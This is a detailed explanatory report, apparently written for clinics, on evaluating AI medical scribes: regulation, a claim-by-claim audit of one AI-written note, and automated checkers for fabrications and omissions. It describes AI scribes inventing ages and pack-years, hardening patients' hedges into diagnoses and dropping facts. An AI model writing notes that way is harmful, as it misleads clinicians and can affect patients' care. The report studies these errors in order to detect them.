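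Under this rule, a scribe designed to supply "Diabetes" for the thirsty woman would probably be a medical device, because her doctor never named the condition. The same goes for a scribe designed to make the kind of diagnostic inference that Vachhani and colleagues want judges to accept. The software may be exempt if it only makes recommendations to a health professional, doesn't replace their judgement, shows how it reached each recommendation and doesn't analyse information from another medical device. The supplier must also notify the TGA.

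Some scribes already in use may do more than summarise. In a TGA report quoted in RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, users said that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician did not state. Developers told the TGA that their products only summarise. *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a set of slides by Harradine from July 2026, reported that the TGA had asked developers what their scribes do and was still reviewing the replies.

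The rule classifies products by their intended purpose, so it doesn't determine whether a particular note is faithful. Whether or not a scribe is a medical device, it may fabricate a symptom or draw an inference that the doctor would reject. Countries also differ in which scribes they count as medical devices. In Great Britain, according to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review isn't one. An Australian buyer should ask the vendor whether the scribe can produce a diagnosis that the doctor didn't state and, if it can, ask for its register entry or the grounds for its exemption.

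## A worked example: one consultation and its note, claim by claim

The paper that proposed the inference-aware standard prints one of its consultations in full and the note a language model wrote from it. The note is fluent and looks competent, and most of its errors are only a few words long.

A man has had a burning pain in the middle of his upper stomach for about three weeks. It comes mostly after he eats, sometimes wakes him at night and goes up into his chest. He has been "popping antacids like candy", but they only help briefly. He feels some nausea but hasn't vomited, swallows normally, and says no when the doctor asks about blood or black stools. He has lost "maybe a couple pounds" without trying.

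He has taken ibuprofen for his knee "pretty much every day" for about six months, and not always with food. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining. He drinks a glass of wine most evenings and quit smoking about ten years ago. He takes Zestril for high blood pressure. Penicillin once gave him a rash, and his father had stomach trouble.

The doctor presses on his abdomen, finds a tender spot at the top and says aloud which signs are absent, including masses. When the man asks if it's serious, the doctor says they'll need to do some tests. These are a breath test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and two sets of blood tests. The doctor stops the ibuprofen "for now", starts a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), advises him on food and wine, and asks him to come back in four weeks. The doctor never says what is causing the pain.

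The note lists two causes under Assessment: peptic ulcer disease (ulcers in the stomach or the first part of the bowel) and gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD), in which stomach acid repeatedly rises into the gullet.

### Sixteen claims under three readings

The table below shows three judgments of each of 16 claims from the note. Under the strict reading, brand names and exact medical synonyms count as equivalent terms. Under the inference-aware reading, the paper's list of details that a reviewer must always flag still applies.

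The commitment-preserving reading allows rewording and implied meanings, but the note must keep the speaker's degree of certainty and attribute each claim to the right person. The note can therefore state a diagnosis only if the doctor gave it. "Flag" means that somebody should check the claim before signing the note, though the claim may still be true.

| | In the consultation | In the note | Strict | Inference-aware | Commitment-preserving |
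|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody mentions his age | "54-year-old male" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 2 | Pain "mostly after I eat" | "worsening after meals" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | "sometimes wakes me up" | "frequently awakening him from sleep" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 4 | Burning "goes up into my chest" | "Pain radiates retrosternally" (behind the breastbone) | Flag | Accept | Accept |
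| 5 | Lost "maybe a couple pounds probably because eating makes the pain worse" | Eating less because of pain, "resulting in approximately 2 lbs" of weight loss | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 6 | Ibuprofen with food "sometimes, but not always" | "often without food" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 7 | Smoked for "about fifteen years" | "15 pack-year history" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 8 | Father had "stomach problems, ulcers" | "Family history is significant for peptic ulcer disease" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
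| 9 | Takes Zestril | Takes lisinopril | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 10 | Nobody mentions alertness or distress | "Alert, in no acute distress" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 11 | Doctor says "No palpable masses" | "No palpable masses" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 12 | Doctor names no cause for the pain | "Peptic ulcer disease" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 13 | Doctor will stop the ibuprofen "for now" | "Discontinue ibuprofen immediately" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
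| 14 | "Follow up in four weeks" | "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 15 | Nobody discusses which antibiotics to use | If the test is positive, treat with "a non-penicillin regimen" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 16 | Nobody mentions endoscopy | Consider "upper endoscopy if symptoms persist" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Three claims are faithful under every reading. Lisinopril is the generic name for Zestril, and "worsening after meals" is nearly what the patient said. The paper's table of verdicts has "postprandial" here, which means the same thing. The doctor said "no palpable masses" aloud, though Ontario's evaluators caught a scribe inventing this kind of finding.

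"Retrosternally" fails only on the strict reading. The chest is larger than the space behind the breastbone, so the man's words don't entail it. But he described a burning that rises from the middle of his upper stomach, and he would probably agree if asked whether he felt it behind his breastbone. The word can therefore count as a translation on the commitment-preserving reading.

### Small changes in how often

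The note reports several things as more frequent than the patient described. He said the pain sometimes wakes him, which became "frequently" in the note. A glass of wine "most evenings" became "nightly", and ibuprofen "pretty much every day" became "daily". The ibuprofen change is harmless, and a busy doctor might let all three pass, but each one makes him look a little more like the textbook patient whose stomach has suffered from ibuprofen and alcohol. This could be the overconfident pattern completion that Kuhn warned of, although one note can't show why a model produced this wording.

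"Often without food" is harder to judge. The doctor asked whether the patient hadn't always taken the ibuprofen with food, and he said, "Sometimes, but not always." A clinician could reasonably take "sometimes" to mean that he often took it without food. But "not always" was the doctor's phrase, and the patient may only have been agreeing with it. "Not always with food" is about as short and needs no interpretation.

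No similar argument supports "frequently". He said "sometimes" unprompted, and nothing later in the conversation suggests he meant more than that.

The change to the ibuprofen plan concerns how long the decision lasts. "Discontinue ibuprofen immediately" correctly records that the man should stop taking the drug, so it is acceptable under both of the other readings. But the doctor said "for now", and the man still has a painful knee. Someone who reads the note in two months won't know that the doctor left open the option of restarting the drug.

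### The weight loss and the father's ulcers

The patient hedged twice about his weight loss. He said "maybe a couple pounds," and the note's "approximately 2 lbs" is still a rough amount. He also offered his own explanation, "probably because eating makes the pain worse," but the note presents it as fact that reduced eating resulted in the loss.

The patient knows whether eating hurts, but he is less able to tell whether that is the only reason he is losing weight. Doctors take unexplained weight loss seriously in a patient with stomach pain because it can be a sign of cancer. The note makes the loss sound explained, so the next doctor may not look into it.

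The note changes the father's history in a similar way, replacing the patient's description with a specific diagnosis and leaving out which relative had it. Under the inference-aware reading, the entry is acceptable because ulcers mentioned alongside stomach problems are very likely peptic ulcers. But the patient was describing someone else's illness in everyday words, and a stomach ulcer can also be cancerous.

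The paper gives four reasons for accepting "peptic ulcer disease" as the patient's own diagnosis: his use of ibuprofen, his symptoms, the *H. pylori* test and his family history. If a reviewer takes the family history from the note instead of the transcript, the note's overstated family history will make its overstated diagnosis look better supported.

### Claims that nobody made

The most surprising entry is "Alert, in no acute distress". The only evidence about distress is the patient's remark that the pain has "been pretty bad". The paper defends the entry as a standard summary for a walking patient with normal vital signs, but neither the transcript nor the note mentions his pulse, temperature or blood pressure.

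Nothing in the conversation supports "54-year-old", but the age probably came from his medical record. The doctor twice refers to information on file, once about the ibuprofen and once about high blood pressure, and a medical record would normally include a date of birth. If the scribe can read the record, the entry is reasonable, and the reviewer should check it there.

"Reassess in 4-8 weeks" doesn't match what the doctor said or the rest of the same sentence, where the patient is asked to follow up in four weeks. A receptionist could book him for week eight, thinking the doctor wanted that. Eight weeks is a common length for a course of a proton pump inhibitor, so the model may have drawn on general knowledge of treatment, but the plan should still contain the interval this doctor chose.

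One sentence in the note shows how hard the inference-aware rules are to apply. It suggests considering a referral to a specialist and an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera on a flexible tube) if the symptoms persist. The paper's verdict covers only the referral, which it accepts as standard care. Under its rules, a judge should flag any procedure that nobody mentioned, so the endoscopy should fail. A judge looking at the whole sentence could therefore defend either passing or failing it.

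The non-penicillin regimen is the most useful of the unspoken claims. Doctors commonly treat *H. pylori* with a combination that includes amoxicillin, a penicillin, and this patient reports a penicillin allergy, so a reminder could prevent a bad reaction. But the doctor hadn't yet diagnosed the infection or chosen a treatment. The software should therefore present the reminder as its own suggestion, not put it in the Plan, where it looks like something the doctor has already considered.

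### The diagnosis

A clinician who read this transcript would probably suspect an ulcer. The patient has suggestive pain and takes a drug that causes ulcers, and the doctor tests him for a bacterium that also causes them. "Peptic ulcer disease" is therefore acceptable under the inference-aware reading, and it is a good guess about what the doctor was thinking.

The best evidence of what the doctor was prepared to say comes near the end, when the patient asked, "Is it serious?" This gave the doctor an obvious chance to name a diagnosis, but the doctor talked about tests. Perhaps the doctor already felt sure and didn't want to worry him, but the doctor didn't commit to an ulcer, so there is no basis for recording one as the diagnosis in the note.

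None of the tests would settle the question either. A positive breath test would show that he has *H. pylori*, but many people carry the bacterium without having an ulcer. The blood tests might show anaemia from bleeding, or they might be normal. Confirming an ulcer usually requires an endoscopy. If the pain goes away on the new tablets, it is quite possible that nobody will check, and "peptic ulcer disease" will stay in his record.

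The layout of the Assessment makes this worse. It lists peptic ulcer disease, "rule out" *H. pylori*, GERD and hypertension in a row, with only the infection marked as uncertain. The hypertension was already in his chart and he confirmed it, but a later reader can't tell that it is better established than the ulcer or the reflux.

### The smoking history in numbers

When the patient said "fifteen", he was talking about years, so "Former smoker with a 15 pack-year history" is precise but only resembles his answer. MD Anderson's *Updated lung cancer screening guidelines expand eligibility criteria* defines pack-years as the number of packs a person smoked per day multiplied by the number of years they smoked. The doctor never asked how much he smoked, so the number of packs per day is missing.

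| Packs per day | Cigarettes per day (20 to a pack) | Pack-years over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.33 | About 27 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |

The note is right only if he averaged one pack a day. That is an ordinary amount, but the transcript supports it no more than it supports half a pack or two packs.

In the United States, the number can determine whether a doctor offers him lung cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) is an expert panel whose grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover at no charge to the patient. Its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2021) recommends a yearly low-dose CT scan for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

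The threshold still appears current. The task force took up recommendations in November 2026 for the first time since March 2025, and according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), it considered drafts on cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, uses the same smoking criteria but stops at age 77, according to the American Lung Association's *USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Recommendation Toolkit*. McDowell's *New Lung Cancer Screening Guideline Increases Eligibility* reports that the American Cancer Society also sets its minimum at 20 pack-years.

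If the man is 54 and quit about ten years ago, he meets the task force's criteria for age and time since quitting, so his eligibility depends only on how much he smoked. He qualifies at 30 pack-years but not at 15. If he smoked for 15 years, he would have needed to average about 27 cigarettes a day to reach the threshold.

His "about" also affects the calculation. To reach 20 pack-years, he would have had to smoke roughly 24 cigarettes a day for 17 years, or roughly 31 a day for 13 years.

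Most smokers smoke less than that, so the invented figure probably makes no difference to him. If it does, it can only cause a missed screening, because 15 is below the threshold. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because a blank would prompt a nurse or a reminder system to ask how much he smoked, while "15 pack-years" suggests somebody has already asked. In about five years, he will have quit too long ago to qualify for screening.

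Nobody stated his age or his pack-years, two of the three numbers needed to decide whether he qualifies. His age is easy to look up. His pack-years might be on file too, and if so the note should use that figure. Otherwise the doctor has to ask.

### Counting the flags

The strict and commitment-preserving readings each flag 12 of the 16 claims, and the inference-aware reading flags five. These counts are only illustrative, because the 16 claims include most of the doubtful ones in the note and leave out dozens that are plainly correct, such as the dose of ibuprofen and the names of the tests. The proportions are therefore much higher than the error rate for the whole note, and they are not evidence about notes in general.

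Strict reviewers and reviewers who check commitment flag the same number of claims, but not all the same ones. A strict reviewer flags "retrosternally" but accepts the loss of "for now", while a reviewer who checks commitment does the reverse. Both flag "peptic ulcer disease", the first because the transcript doesn't entail it and the second because the doctor hasn't said it. The second would accept it as soon as the doctor said it.

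Some of the verdicts could reasonably go the other way. If the man's age is in his record and the reviewer may use the record, every count falls by one. A more lenient reviewer who accepted "often without food" and the family history would lower the commitment-preserving count by another two. A very literal reviewer would reject lisinopril, as the paper's strict judge did, and raise the strict count to 13.

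All three readings flag the age, "frequently", the pack-years, "4-8 weeks" and the endoscopy, so a clinic could start with those even if its staff disagreed about everything else. But the list omits the ulcer, because the inference-aware reading doesn't flag it. A reviewer who used only that reading would miss the most important problem in the note, since the ulcer is the claim most likely to affect how other doctors treat the patient.

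### Two errors that the note does not contain

The paper's table for this consultation gives verdicts on 15 claims. The strict judge flagged 12 of them, including the only two that the inference-aware judge flagged. The paper calls those two genuine hallucinations. One is a family history of colorectal cancer, and the other is an allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics.

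Neither is in the printed note, where the only family history is of peptic ulcer disease and the only allergy is to penicillin. Other table entries also differ from the note. The table has "postprandial" where the note has "after meals", describes the ulcer as "NSAID induced" (caused by anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen), and mentions the penicillin rash, which the note leaves out. The table may describe another version of the note, or the researchers may have added the two errors to test the judges, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

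This weakens the paper's conclusion that a judge can accept inferences without becoming lenient towards real fabrications. The paper cites the agreement on these errors as confirmation, but a cancer that nobody mentioned and an allergy to the wrong drug are easy to catch. The printed note also contains harder errors, including the pack-years, the doubled follow-up interval and the change from "sometimes" to "frequently", and the table has no verdict on any of them. The inference-aware judge might have flagged all three, since the paper's rules seem to require it for at least the first two, but the published example doesn't show that it did.

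### Rewriting the five worst lines

These five lines could do the most harm, either because a later doctor might act on them or because they make the note look complete where information is missing.

| The note's version | A more faithful version |
|---|---|
| "Peptic ulcer disease; rule out H. pylori co-infection; gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD); hypertension." | "Burning upper abdominal pain, cause not yet established; testing for H. pylori. Hypertension." |
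| "Former smoker with a 15 pack-year history, quit 10 years ago." | "Smoked for about 15 years, quit about 10 years ago. Amount per day not asked." |
| Reduced eating "due to pain with eating, resulting in approximately 2 lbs of unintentional weight loss." | "Has lost maybe a couple of pounds without trying; thinks this is probably because eating makes the pain worse." |
| "Family history is significant for peptic ulcer disease." | "Says father had 'stomach problems, ulcers'." |
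| "Alert, in no acute distress." | Leave out unless the doctor adds it. |

If the doctor does suspect an ulcer, the new Assessment is less useful than the old one. But the doctor can add "possible peptic ulcer" in a few seconds, and the note will then record the doctor's own opinion. "Co-infection" should be removed either way, because it suggests that *H. pylori* would be a second infection, and nobody has mentioned another one.

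The smoking line is slightly longer than the original but contains one fewer fact. It also shows the doctor which question to ask at the four-week visit. The weight line keeps the patient's explanation and attributes it to him, so the next doctor can decide whether to believe it.

Most of the other flagged claims need only a small edit. "Frequently" can become "sometimes", and "discontinue ibuprofen immediately" can become "stop ibuprofen for now". The doctor can delete "Reassess in 4-8 weeks" because the correct interval follows it. The doctor can adopt the endoscopy and the non-penicillin regimen if they seem like good ideas.

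A claim-by-claim check can't find what the note leaves out. The patient was taking antacids "like candy", but the note records only that he was using them, so a reader wouldn't guess that he might be taking too many. The Plan omits the doctor's advice not to lie down right after eating. The note also reduces "I got a rash from it years ago" to "Allergic to penicillin". A doctor choosing an antibiotic for him would want to know about the rash, because an old rash may carry much less risk than a reaction that stopped him breathing.

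## Checking notes automatically

Finding that "sometimes" had become "frequently" in the stomach-pain note took a close reading. Few clinics can read every note that closely, so developers and buyers use software to compare notes with transcripts. Some checkers work well when the source is a written record. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. Checkers have more trouble when the source is a conversation, and much more trouble detecting information that a note leaves out.

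### How the main checkers work

Early metrics compared the wording of a generated note with that of a note a clinician wrote. ROUGE, for years the standard score for summaries, counts the words and phrases the two share. "Denies chest pain" and "Reports chest pain" share two words out of three, so a note with the wrong answer can score almost as well as a correct one. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Thai consultations, reports that such scores agree inconsistently with doctors' judgements and fail to detect important omissions.

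MEDCON, a metric from 2023, compares medical concepts instead of words. It handles synonyms, but it can't distinguish "has asthma", "may have asthma" and "no asthma", because all three contain the same concept. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, add that it ignores procedures and activities, which make up most of a therapist's note.

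Most current checkers test claims, in four steps:

1. Split the note into single claims. "Stopped ramipril for three weeks in March" becomes "stopped ramipril", "the break lasted three weeks" and "the break was in March".
2. Find the passages of the transcript that bear on each claim, or supply the whole transcript.
3. Decide whether the transcript supports the claim.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score, or flag the note if any claim fails.

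Splitting a note into claims can introduce errors. If the software turns "possible asthma" into "has asthma", it will test a claim that isn't in the note. One metric, FactEHR, guards against this by discarding any claim that the note doesn't entail.

Checkers differ most in how they determine whether a claim has support. An entailment model takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Checkers usually count a claim as supported only if the passage entails it.

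A question-answering checker, such as QuestEval from 2021, generates questions from one text and compares the answers it finds in both. For example, "How long was the break?" should get the answer "three weeks" from both the note and the transcript. Questions drawn from the transcript can also expose omissions, because the note will have no answer to a question about something it leaves out. But "What condition does she have?" gets the answer "asthma" from both "has asthma" and "may have asthma", so this method misses a dropped hedge unless one of the questions is about certainty.

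An LLM judge returns a verdict, a score or a list of errors. It can read the whole conversation at once and apply whatever standard the clinic chooses, but its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions.

### What to check the note against

Researchers often use a clinician's own note as the answer key, but clinicians leave things out on purpose, so a checker may count a true statement in the scribe's note as an invention. Clinicians also write down things that nobody said aloud, and the checker then counts these as omissions by the scribe.

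Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, show how much the first problem matters. Their checker splits a generated note into single facts, matches them against the clinician's note, and looks up the unmatched facts in the transcript. Across eight note-writing models, the transcript supported 92% of the content that first looked like additions. Hossain and colleagues address the other problem by having five AI judges vote on whether the transcript entails each claim in the clinician's note.

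Clinicians' notes also contain plain mistakes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their audit of three scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could affect care. Hardening accounted for 107 of the 1,030 discrepancies in one collection and 56 of the 703 in the other. In one note, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

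The transcript is therefore the better reference for checking notes, but a checker that relies on it will also rely on its errors. Latif and colleagues also planted errors in transcripts and found that repetition elsewhere in the conversation repaired 38.6% of the damage. A negative flipped to a positive was more likely to reach the note when nobody had repeated the point. The note would then be wrong even though it matched the transcript.

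### One hedge through an entailment check

Suppose a patient says, "I might have asthma," and the note reads "Has asthma." The checker has to test whether the patient's statement, if true, guarantees the note's claim. It doesn't, because someone who might have asthma might not have it, so the checker should flag the claim.

If she says "I have asthma" and the note says "May have asthma", the claim passes, because a firm statement supports a weaker one. An entailment check should therefore catch hardening but miss the opposite error, in which a note makes a firm statement sound doubtful. Running the check in both directions catches both:

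| The patient said | The note says | Do her words entail the note's? | Do the note's words entail hers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I might have asthma" | "Has asthma" | No | Yes | Hardened |
| "I might have asthma" | "May have asthma" | Yes | Yes | Same strength |
| "I have asthma" | "May have asthma" | Yes | No | Softened |
| "I have asthma" | "No asthma" | No | No | Contradicted |

The reverse check only makes sense between a claim and the statement it came from, because no short note could entail everything in a conversation.

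Real entailment models estimate probabilities and can get this wrong. Suppose a model gives "Has asthma" a 55% chance of being entailed by "I might have asthma". A checker that accepts the most likely label will pass the claim. One that requires at least 90% will flag it, but will also flag more faithful claims.

### Where conversation defeats the check

**The evidence may be split between a question and its answer.** Suppose a doctor asks, "Any chest pain?", the patient says, "No", and the note reads "Denies chest pain." A checker that compares the note with one sentence at a time will wrongly flag it, because neither sentence entails it alone. Developers can avoid this by keeping the two turns together or rewriting them as a statement, such as "The patient said she had no chest pain."

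**A withdrawn statement can still match word for word.** In the thumb spica case, a checker that looks for the best-matching sentence would treat the clinician's retracted proposal as strong support for "Plan: thumb spica" and look no further. Fox (2026), in the conference talk *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes*, makes the same point about matching a statement to words somewhere in the transcript, and argues that a faithful note must preserve the final agreed decision. The checker therefore needs the turns that follow the match, and it needs the whole transcript to catch a correction made ten minutes later.

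**The source may have two readings.** If a doctor asks "No chest pain?" and the patient says "Yeah", an entailment model might give "Denies chest pain" a probability near 50%. It could give the same probability when the answer is clear but only partly supports the claim, so the probability alone doesn't show which answers need clarifying.

### How well checkers did on VeriGray

Ding and colleagues built a benchmark called VeriGray to test checkers on doubtful cases as well as clear ones. They took source documents and their summaries from an earlier benchmark and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, for a total of 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. Two graduate students labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work, then rechecked many of the labels that conflicted with the output of at least one of five language models.

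| Label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | 61% |
| Implicitly supported (entailed, but not spelled out in full) | 13% |
| Fabricated | 12% |
| Contradicting | About 3% |
| Out-Dependent (needs outside knowledge) | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Under 1% |

The few remaining sentences stated no facts. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source, compared with 32% of Qwen3-8B's.

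The best checker was GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the annotators had used. Its balanced accuracy was 83.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of unfaithful sentences that the checker flags and the share of faithful ones that it accepts. This checker flagged 72.0% of the unfaithful sentences, so it must have accepted about 95.2% of the faithful ones:

(72.0 + 95.2) ÷ 2 = 83.6

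Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because most sentences are faithful. A checker that accepted every sentence would be right about 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% because it would catch none of the errors.

Ding and colleagues removed the Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences before calculating these scores, so 83.6% describes performance on the clearer cases. When they had language models assign the detailed labels, every model missed most of the sentences in those two groups. The models usually labeled Out-Dependent sentences as faithful. The Ambiguous group has at most about 20 sentences, too few to measure a checker's performance well.

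The benchmark results do support using a checker to sort claims. The best checker labeled over 60% of sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. If that held for clinical notes, a reviewer could spend most of their time on the remaining sentences.

There is little reason to assume that VeriGray's results would carry over to clinical conversations. Its sources are written texts, and Ding and colleagues removed any that contradicted themselves. A consultation in which a patient denies chest pain and later describes chest tightness would probably have been excluded. VeriGray therefore doesn't test self-corrections, split answers or most of what makes clinical talk hard to summarise. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current ones may well score higher.

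### Missing information

Researchers have paid less attention to omissions than to hallucinations. In *dont ignore omissions*, Reiter (2026) searched an early-2024 copy of the main archive of language-technology papers and found about five times as many papers on hallucination as on omission.

In the companion study, Fox and colleagues repaired clinicians' notes until the notes matched a checked list of facts from the transcript, then made a copy of each with a single planted error. The copy lacked a fact in 293 pairs and had an added or altered one in 202. Eight versions of an LLM judge scored the flawed and clean notes separately. The researchers then calculated the fraction of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would give 0.5.

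The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. A judge from another model family showed the same gap between added or altered content and omissions. Letting the judge reason for longer improved its scores but did not close the gap.

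The judge probably misses omissions more often because it can look up a false statement, but a missing allergy leaves nothing in the note to look up. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, only a quarter to a third of the time.

Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and automatically optimising the prompt all failed to fix the problem. What helped was listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note. *MED-OMIT*, a metric first posted in 2023, had already used such a list to measure omissions. Fox and colleagues tried two versions of the idea:

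| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps: list the facts, grade them, check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its severity |
| One long prompt with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |

Even these methods miss most omissions. In the team's audit of commercial scribes, about 15 notes in 100 had a verified omission. At the rates in the table, the method with separate steps would flag about four of those 15 and two of the other 85. Of the 94 notes it passed, 11 would still have an omission. A clinician therefore learns very little from a pass, which lowers the chance of an omission only from about 15% to about 12%.

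Neither method did well when a note left out the main statement of a fact but still contained a restatement of it. The method with separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes. It was also worse than ordinary judges at spotting added or altered content, since inventing a symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. A clinic that uses it needs another checker for fabrications.

The thresholds also failed on real scribes' notes. The long prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of the notes in which the audit hadn't verified any error. Some of the latter may have had real omissions that the audit didn't count, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. After the researchers reset the threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of those without a verified error.

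Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and one of the two methods is their own design. They released the benchmark, the prompts and most of the verdicts, so others can check the results. The large gap in detection between additions and omissions is more convincing than the exact rates, because it appeared in all eight designs and in a second model family.

### Is a dropped hedge an addition or an omission?

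Fox and colleagues' long prompt classes hardening as both an omission and an alteration. Its list of omissions includes a diagnosis recorded without the clinician's uncertainty, and its list of altered content includes a "possible" diagnosis that has become definite. The study doesn't give a separate detection rate for hardening, so how well checkers catch it has to be inferred from how they work.

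If a patient says "I might have asthma" and the note reads "Has asthma", the overstated claim appears in the note, so a checker can compare it with the conversation and see the difference. Judges should therefore detect this kind of overstatement fairly well, as they do altered content.

A note can omit a qualification made in a separate sentence and still contain only supported claims. Suppose a doctor says, "It's more likely your stomach than your heart. I can't rule the heart out yet, though." If the note records only "Gastrointestinal cause more likely than cardiac", the transcript supports every word of it, and most judges would probably overlook the missing caution.

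Checking a list of facts can hide hardening too. If the software lists "asthma" as a fact and finds "Has asthma" in the note, it may mark the fact as present even if asthma was only suspected. In one experiment, an automatic optimiser wrote longer instructions for this step, including a rule that a confirmed diagnosis doesn't match a suspected one. On new consultations, the longer instructions did no better at detecting omissions overall. The experiment didn't test hardening separately, so the rule may still help with that.

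Using both kinds of check is safest. An entailment check on each claim in the note should catch "Has asthma", and checking the note against a list of facts that keeps the speakers' hedges might reveal that "can't rule the heart out" is missing.

### What to test before trusting a checker

A vendor's score may measure something other than what the buyer needs. Kalavantavanich and colleagues' main metrics check whether the note includes each fact from the consultation and whether the transcript explicitly supports each statement in the note. The support metric accepts medical synonyms but penalises inferences, which puts it close to the strict standard. The researchers also trained a small model to score well on both metrics. It then beat a much larger model on completeness by more than ten points, but completeness was one of the measures it had been trained to maximise. A buyer should ask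 whether the vendor trained its scribe with the same checker it uses to report results.

Buyers can run a useful test themselves by taking transcripts of role-played consultations, writing accurate notes for them and then planting one error in each copy:

| In the consultation | In the test note | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I might have asthma" | "Has asthma" | Flag the hardening |
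| "Penicillin put me in intensive care" | "Possible penicillin reaction" | Flag the softening |
| Doctor proposes a spica, then replaces it with a brace | "Plan: thumb spica" | Flag the withdrawn plan |
| "Any fever?" "No." | "Denies fever" | Accept |
| Nobody mentions fever | "Denies fever" | Flag the invented denial |
| "No chest pain?" "Yeah." | "Denies chest pain" | Send the exchange to the clinician |
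| "Penicillin gave me a rash" | No allergy recorded | Name the missing allergy |

The results should show detection and false alarm rates separately for each kind of error. A single average could hide that a checker catches every wrong dose but no missing allergies. Deleting a "not" from one transcript while leaving the recording intact would also help test whether the checker ever uses the audio.

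The test needs plenty of accurate notes as well as flawed ones. A checker that wrongly flags one accurate note in ten has a 12% chance of flagging none in a sample of 20, so the absence of false flags in a small sample is weak evidence that the checker rarely makes them. The notes should also be new to the vendor. One of Fox and colleagues' prompts flagged two of 22 clean notes (9.1%) during development, but 21.9% of clean notes from consultations it had not been tuned on.

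## When reviewers disagree, and what their instructions do to the error rate

Before a buyer can test a checker, somebody has to decide which claims in the test notes are wrong, and reviewers often disagree. For example, when a patient answers "No chest pain?" with "Yeah" and the draft reads "Denies chest pain", one reviewer may accept the entry while another flags it. If these two reviewers each checked a hundred notes by the same scribe, they could easily report different error rates.

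### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of claims to which two reviewers give the same label. It makes reviewers look better than they are when most claims are fine, because two people who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they barely read the notes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

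Suppose two reviewers check 100 claims and each flags 20. They flag 10 of the same claims and both accept 70, so they agree on 80. If each had flagged 20 claims at random, both would flag a given claim 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would accept it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%:

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These reviewers achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

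Kappa depends heavily on how common errors are. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) therefore uses a different coefficient, Gwet's AC1, because kappa can drop to zero or below when nearly every item gets the same label, even if the reviewers hardly ever differ. AC1 uses a lower estimate of chance agreement in such cases. The table shows three pairs of reviewers who each agree on 80 claims out of 100:

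| Claims each reviewer flags | Claims both flag | Claims both accept | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

The reviewers in the bottom row never flag the same claim. Their kappa reflects this, but their AC1 is the best of the three. A buyer should therefore ask for the counts behind any coefficient.

Correcting for chance lowers some agreement figures much more than others. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested whether doubtful diagnoses in AI-written notes spread into later summaries. Its human check agreed on 22 of 24 pairs (91.7%), with a kappa of 0.83. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, two AI reviewers agreed on 86.2% of possible errors, but their kappa was only 0.44. Both reviewers rejected most of the possible errors, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time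 by chance.

A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers were answering the right question. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported by the record.

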